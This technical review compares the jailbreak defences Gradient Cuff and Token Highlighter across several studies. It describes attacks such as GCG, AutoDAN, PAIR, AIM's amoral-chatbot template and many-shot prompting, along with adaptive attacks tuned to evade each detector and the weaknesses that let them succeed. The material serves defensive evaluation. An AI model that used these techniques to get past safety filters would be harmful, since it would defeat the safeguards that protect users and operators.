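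Gradient Cuff increased running time about 11-fold and peak memory by 62%. Batching, in which the graphics processor works on many answers at once, keeps the running time from growing 110-fold.

Gradient Cuff needs only ten answers from the model to reject a prompt at step 1. On Llama-2 this took 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.42 seconds without a defence. The early exit, which Hu and colleagues present as a saving, does little for ordinary users. It mostly shortens the wait for prompts the model was likely to refuse anyway. Step 1 stops only about one harmless prompt in 100, so nearly everyone with a legitimate question waits for both steps.

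The measurements also come from a single ten-token prompt on an otherwise idle 80 GB processor. Batching works well there because one short answer leaves most of the hardware unused. A busy commercial service already uses that capacity for other customers' messages, so the extra answers would displace some of them, and the true overhead could be much closer to 110 times than to 11. Longer prompts would also need more memory for each answer in the batch.

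Hu and colleagues argue that some overhead is unavoidable and that people may avoid a service without proper safeguards. This is a reasonable case for accepting some overhead, but it does not show that Gradient Cuff is the best use of extra time and memory. The perplexity filter added 0.03 seconds and no memory, and on Llama-2 it came within three points of Gradient Cuff on every attack except PAIR (a gap of 3.4 points), translation (7.8) and Base64 (76).

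### Models outside the Llama family

Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat come from the same base model, so success on both gives little evidence that Gradient Cuff works on other designs. To address this, Hu and colleagues ran a small test on Google's Gemma-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. They used Base64, which works the same way for any model, and GCG prompts they had optimised against Vicuna. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

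| Model and attack | No defence | Gradient Cuff | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GCG from Vicuna | 89 | 91 | 97 | 91 |
| Gemma, Base64 | 1 | 66 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2, GCG from Vicuna | 76 | 97 | 100 | 77 |
| Qwen2, Base64 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 0 |

The Base64 results are impressive because the undefended models almost never refused these prompts and no other defence in the table helped. They show that a model can tend to refuse altered versions of a prompt even when it doesn't refuse the original. The GCG prompts are a much weaker test, since both models already refused most of them.

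Hu and colleagues did not have time during peer review to generate AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP prompts for these models. Those attacks produce readable text, the kind Gradient Cuff performed worst against on Vicuna. The results also lack benign refusal rates, so a score of 100% could come from a threshold that also blocks many harmless prompts.

### Attacks designed with Gradient Cuff in view

The attackers in the main tests did not know about the defence. Hu and colleagues therefore built adaptive versions of three attacks and ran them against Gradient Cuff with σ at 5%. The percentage refused changed as follows:

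| Attack | Llama-2, standard | Llama-2, adaptive | Vicuna, standard | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8 | 98.6 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| PAIR | 77.0 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 35.6 |
| TAP | 95.0 | 89.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |

Most of the rates barely changed under the adaptive attacks. The adaptive GCG prompts had smaller gradient norms, but their median on Vicuna, which fell from 876 to 636, was still almost five times the detection threshold of 131. The figure for standard TAP on Vicuna is less certain, because an earlier version of the paper gave it as 64.6%, with the same 56.2% for the adaptive attack. That would make the drop 8.4 points instead of 0.8.

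Gradient Cuff's clear failure was against PAIR on Vicuna. The adaptive version of the attack nearly halved the refusal rate, so almost two in three prompts got an answer. Hu and colleagues call the overall effect of adaptive PAIR and TAP mild, which is too generous for this result. The rival defenses did worse, though. Gradient Cuff's refusal rate against adaptive PAIR was 91% higher than SmoothLLM's and 82% higher than the perplexity filter's, both of which were about 19%.

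These figures are best read as an upper limit on Gradient Cuff's robustness, because the developers of a defence have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for an attack that defeats it. Only the adaptive GCG attack searched directly for prompts that would also work at the shifted points, and Hu and colleagues note that this requirement makes a successful prompt much harder to find.

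## Token Highlighter and later tests of both methods

Token Highlighter, the same team's second defence, needs only one extra pass through the protected model. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, counts Gradient Cuff among the defences whose repeated queries "may incur unacceptable inference costs". An extended version (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) contains the full results.

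### How Token Highlighter works

A successful jailbreak prompt often gets the model to begin its answer with words of agreement such as "Sure, here's". Token Highlighter measures how likely the model is to agree, finds the tokens in the prompt that most affect that likelihood, and weakens them before the model answers.

The software first feeds the model the prompt followed by a fixed sentence y, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the sentence and combines them into the affirmation loss:

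affirmation loss = −log P(y | x)

A low loss means the model is likely to begin its response with this sentence. The model doesn't generate any text at this point, so there is no random sampling, and Token Highlighter can calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it as Gradient Cuff does.

The next step gives every token in the prompt an influence score, which is the length of the gradient with respect to that token's embedding xᵢ:

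influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken over xᵢ

A high score means a small change in the token's embedding would greatly change the chance of agreement. Token Highlighter selects the highest-scoring fraction of tokens, α, which Hu and colleagues set at a quarter. In a 40-token prompt, it would select ten.

The last step, soft removal, multiplies the selected embeddings by a factor β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues used a β of 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama-2. They shrink the embeddings rather than delete the tokens because earlier work had found that deletion makes answers to harmless prompts considerably worse.

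A token that makes agreement less likely can have as high an influence score as one that makes it more likely, so soft removal could weaken a word that would otherwise have triggered a refusal. Hu and colleagues tested three versions of the agreeing sentence, one of them just "Here is", and got nearly the same results with each.

Token Highlighter alters a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, harmless or not, and then passes the prompt to the model, which may refuse it. Unlike Gradient Cuff, it has no step that blocks prompts, so an operator can't set a target benign refusal rate, σ, and has to adjust α and β while checking the quality of the answers.

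The highlighted tokens can also help explain a refusal, and IBM includes the method in ICX360, its toolkit for explaining the output of language models. Hu and colleagues give three examples for each of two attacks, GCG and TAP. In the GCG examples, all the highlighted tokens were in the string the attack had added. In the TAP examples, they included role-play instructions and demands that the answer begin with "Sure". In harmless prompts and undisguised harmful ones, the method highlighted words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and question marks. The highlighted tokens are only indirect evidence of why the model refused, because the method identifies what affected its willingness to agree.

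### The head-to-head on Vicuna

Hu and colleagues compared their two methods on 100 AdvBench instructions. They kept four of the earlier attacks and added two, many-shot and AIM. The many-shot attack puts 32 invented exchanges before the request, and in each one an assistant agrees to do something harmful. AIM is a fixed template with instructions to play an amoral chatbot that never refuses.

They measured the attack success rate by having LLaMA-Guard-2 judge the model's answers. To measure usefulness, they ran the model on the 805 ordinary requests in AlpacaEval. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. All figures below are percentages for Vicuna.

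| Attack | No defence | Gradient Cuff | Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87 | 19 | 14 | 46 |
| AutoDAN | 89 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| PAIR | 48 | 26 | 27 | 46 |
| TAP | 63 | 39 | 38 | 50 |
| Many-shot | 66 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| AIM | 85 | 83 | 5 | 85 |
| Average attack success | 73.0 | 40.8 | 14.2 | 46.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 75.1 |

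Both versions of the paper give Gradient Cuff's average as 24.3% in the text, but the six values in the extended version's table average 40.8%. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They use the lower figure to say that Token Highlighter reduced attack success by 20.7% more than Gradient Cuff did. With the table's average, the advantage would be about 83%.

Token Highlighter's lead depends heavily on β. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 more than triples the attack success rate, which then exceeds Gradient Cuff's, although the win rate is also slightly higher. Comparing the methods at similar win rates is fairer. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.4, Token Highlighter had a win rate of 73.3%, almost the same as Gradient Cuff's, and an attack success rate of 33.5%, about seven points lower than Gradient Cuff's. The gap was 27 points at the default settings.

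The same adjustment for usefulness reduces the measured benefit of choosing tokens by gradient. Hu and colleagues shrank randomly selected tokens as a control, which left attack success at 55.0%, compared with 14.2% for Token Highlighter. But random selection also did less damage to ordinary answers, with a win rate of 74.3%. Token Highlighter had a similar win rate at β = 0.4, where its attack success rate was 46.3%. At that win rate, choosing tokens by gradient lowered attack success by about nine points rather than 41.

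Gradient Cuff's settings also differed from those in its original tests. Hu and colleagues used four shifts instead of ten, which reduced the number of answers from 110 to 50. They also raised μ from 0.02 to 0.25, which made each shift 12.5 times as long. Shifts of that size might garble harmless and jailbreak prompts alike, which would make the gradient norm less useful for telling them apart. Gradient Cuff might have done better with its original settings.

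The Llama-2 results don't show which method is better, because only 11.5% of the attacks succeeded on it without any defence. Both methods lowered that to just under 2%, with win rates of about 74%.

### Why AIM gets past Gradient Cuff

AIM succeeded on 83% of tries against Gradient Cuff, almost as often as with no defence. The flat-surface limit may explain this. If the model reliably answers a prompt and its shifted versions, Gradient Cuff has no change in refusals to detect. AIM's template also forbids answers containing "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", so the keyword check could miss a refusal of a shifted version.

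Hu and colleagues tested neither explanation. Measuring the refusal loss around AIM prompts with a judge that doesn't rely on keywords would help distinguish between them. AIM also defeats Token Highlighter at β = 0.4, but raising α to 0.75 lowers AIM's success rate to 11%. The template may contain so many influential tokens that the method weakens too few of them at the default α.

Hu and colleagues also attacked Token Highlighter with adaptive versions of GCG and TAP. Adaptive GCG, which optimised its string against the altered embeddings, raised attack success on Vicuna by about ten percentage points. Hu and colleagues call this increase minor, but it is large relative to the 14% that standard GCG achieved. Adaptive TAP succeeded about four points more often than standard TAP.

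### Tests by the developers of SelfGrader

In 2026, *SelfGrader* compared both methods with a new detector, which has a model grade how dangerous a prompt is and reads the model's probabilities for the possible scores. The comparison covered six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, prompts collected from the internet, harmful requests in Bengali, and ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns.

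The paper reports two measures for each defence. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that get past both the defence and the model's own safety training. The pass guardrail rate, or PGR, is the share that get past the defence, regardless of how the model then responds. All figures are percentages. The Vicuna-13B averages exclude the internet prompts, on which Gradient Cuff ran out of memory.

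| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Gradient Cuff | Attack success, Token Highlighter | PGR, Gradient Cuff | Benign refusals, Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.9 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 50.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 56.4 | 17.1 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 11.1 |

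Neither method was consistently better. Gradient Cuff did better on Vicuna-13B and Token Highlighter did better on Qwen2.5, while they differed by only about one point on Llama-3. On Vicuna-13B, however, Gradient Cuff was again weak against AutoDAN, which succeeded on 56% of tries, compared with 29% under Token Highlighter.

On Llama-3, Gradient Cuff kept attack success low but refused many harmless requests, including 51% of programming tasks, 24% of AlpacaEval instructions and 15% of school mathematics problems. It refused only 10% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests written to sound dangerous. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so a 24% refusal rate suggests that the threshold was badly calibrated for Llama-3. If the threshold had been set on similar prompts with σ at 5%, Gradient Cuff would have refused far fewer harmless requests but probably missed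 more attacks.

On Qwen3.5, Gradient Cuff had the opposite problem and let every jailbreak prompt through, although hardly any produced a harmful answer. If the model was refusing them, step 1 should have blocked most. One likely explanation is that Qwen3.5 refuses in words that the keyword check doesn't recognise. In that case both steps would fail, because the refusal loss would appear to be 1 whether or not the model refused. The zero benign refusal rate fits this explanation too.

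*SelfGrader* reports a benign refusal rate of about 99% for Token Highlighter on all four models, which is hard to accept. Token Highlighter has no rule for blocking prompts, so the figure depends on whatever rule the testers added. If they counted a prompt as blocked whenever the method highlighted something, the rate would be near 100%, but nearly every attack would also count as blocked. Instead, the paper reports that Token Highlighter let through 88% of the jailbreak prompts in the table's Vicuna-13B comparison and all of them on Qwen3.5. Hu and colleagues also measured a 70% win rate on Vicuna-7B, which would be unlikely if the method made the model refuse nearly all ordinary questions.

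The Bengali prompts add a language that the original translation tests did not cover. On Vicuna-13B, Gradient Cuff reduced their success rate from 25% to 0.6%. On Qwen2.5, it let 88% of the prompts through, and 5.4% succeeded with or without it. Good results on translated prompts with one model therefore do not necessarily carry over to another.

### Delay, memory and adaptive attacks

On Llama-3, *SelfGrader* measured an added delay of 39.76 seconds for Gradient Cuff and 27.78 seconds for Token Highlighter, while the undefended model took 0.86 seconds. In its developers' own test, Gradient Cuff added only about four seconds but used about 16 GB of extra memory, compared with 1.8 GB in the later test. The difference could be because the later test generated fewer answers at once, which saves memory but takes longer.

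Token Highlighter's delay of 27.78 seconds is more surprising because the method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model before the answer. In a test on 25 AlpacaEval prompts, Hu and colleagues found that it was the only defence to combine a short running time with low attack success and a high win rate. The delay may include generating the final answer or reflect an inefficient implementation. The method's 29 GB of extra memory, about 16 times as much as Gradient Cuff needed, is easier to explain because the backward pass requires storing many intermediate results.

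Gradient Cuff did well on Llama-3 against three adaptive attacks, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts in response to feedback. It cut their average success rate from 51% without a defence to 2%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which works over several turns, fell from 91% to 1%. The reductions are impressive, but a detector that refuses a quarter of harmless prompts has an advantage against any attack. None of the three attacks searches directly for prompts with a flat refusal-loss surface, so they don't test Gradient Cuff's most obvious weakness.

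### Ranking jailbreak prompts above harmless ones

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gradient Cuff on ten attacks and four models. The paper's own detector, MTK, compares a prompt with known harmless and harmful prompts at every layer of the model and looks for unusual changes in which known prompts it most resembles.

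They reported AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random jailbreak prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low result.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
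| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.537 | 0.578 |
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

On Llama-3, Gradient Cuff did worse than random guessing. Its lowest score was 0.187, against an attack called SAA, which means it usually rated harmless prompts as more suspicious than the attacks.

Either a flat refusal-loss surface or the scoring method could produce such a result. Gradient Cuff has two steps and no single suspicion score, so a tester has to decide how to combine the steps into one. If the tester ranked prompts by gradient norm alone, a prompt that the model refused every time, with or without shifts, would have a norm of zero and rank among the least suspicious, even though step 1 would have blocked it. Llama-3 resists many attacks without an added defense, so this mistake could pull the AUROC well below 0.5.

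Zhang and colleagues report another result that conflicts with the low scores. In a separate test on Llama-2, Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG prompts while refusing 5% of harmless ones. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, yet the main comparison gives 0.570 for GCG on the same model. The separate test drew its harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, while the main comparison used real users' prompts from ToxicChat and alarming but harmless ones from OR-Bench.

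The OR-Bench prompts do not seem to explain the gap. When Zhang and colleagues used them as the harmless prompts in the separate test, Gradient Cuff still caught 90% of the attacks and refused 12% of the harmless prompts, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.79. The ToxicChat prompts would therefore have to be exceptionally difficult, unless the attacks or the scoring also differed. Until someone explains the conflict, the separate test is the more useful guide because it reports rates at a stated threshold, which is how an operator would use the detector.

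It also shows that adding alarming but harmless prompts to Gradient Cuff's calibration data lowered the method's refusals of such prompts from 12% to 8%, but reduced the share of attacks caught from 90% to 85%.

Gradient Cuff can stop some attacks that exploit gaps in safety training, although Zhang and colleagues also classify it as unable to defend against them. Their example is Base64, but Gradient Cuff stopped most Base64 prompts in the original tests. Zhang and colleagues' own results for requests in Zulu range from 0.456 on Mistral to 0.907 on Vicuna, so its success against this kind of attack again depends on the model.

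### GradSafe and the problem of thresholds

GradSafe appears in both sets of tests. It pairs a prompt with an agreeing reply, calculates the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and compares it with gradients from known unsafe prompts. It therefore measures something closer to Token Highlighter's affirmation loss than to Gradient Cuff's refusal loss, but like Gradient Cuff, it blocks prompts.

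On Llama-3, *SelfGrader* found that GradSafe refused under 1% of harmless prompts but let through 63% of jailbreak prompts, leaving attack success almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that optimised GCG prompts to evade GradSafe, which caught only 12% of those prompts on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues did not build an equivalent attack for Gradient Cuff, so Gradient Cuff's better results against adaptive attacks come from easier tests.

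Gradient Cuff refused ordinary programming tasks on Llama-3, which suggests that its thresholds transfer poorly to new kinds of prompt, as GradSafe's did to real conversations. An operator would need to calibrate Gradient Cuff on traffic from their own service and recalibrate it whenever the model or its users' requests changed.
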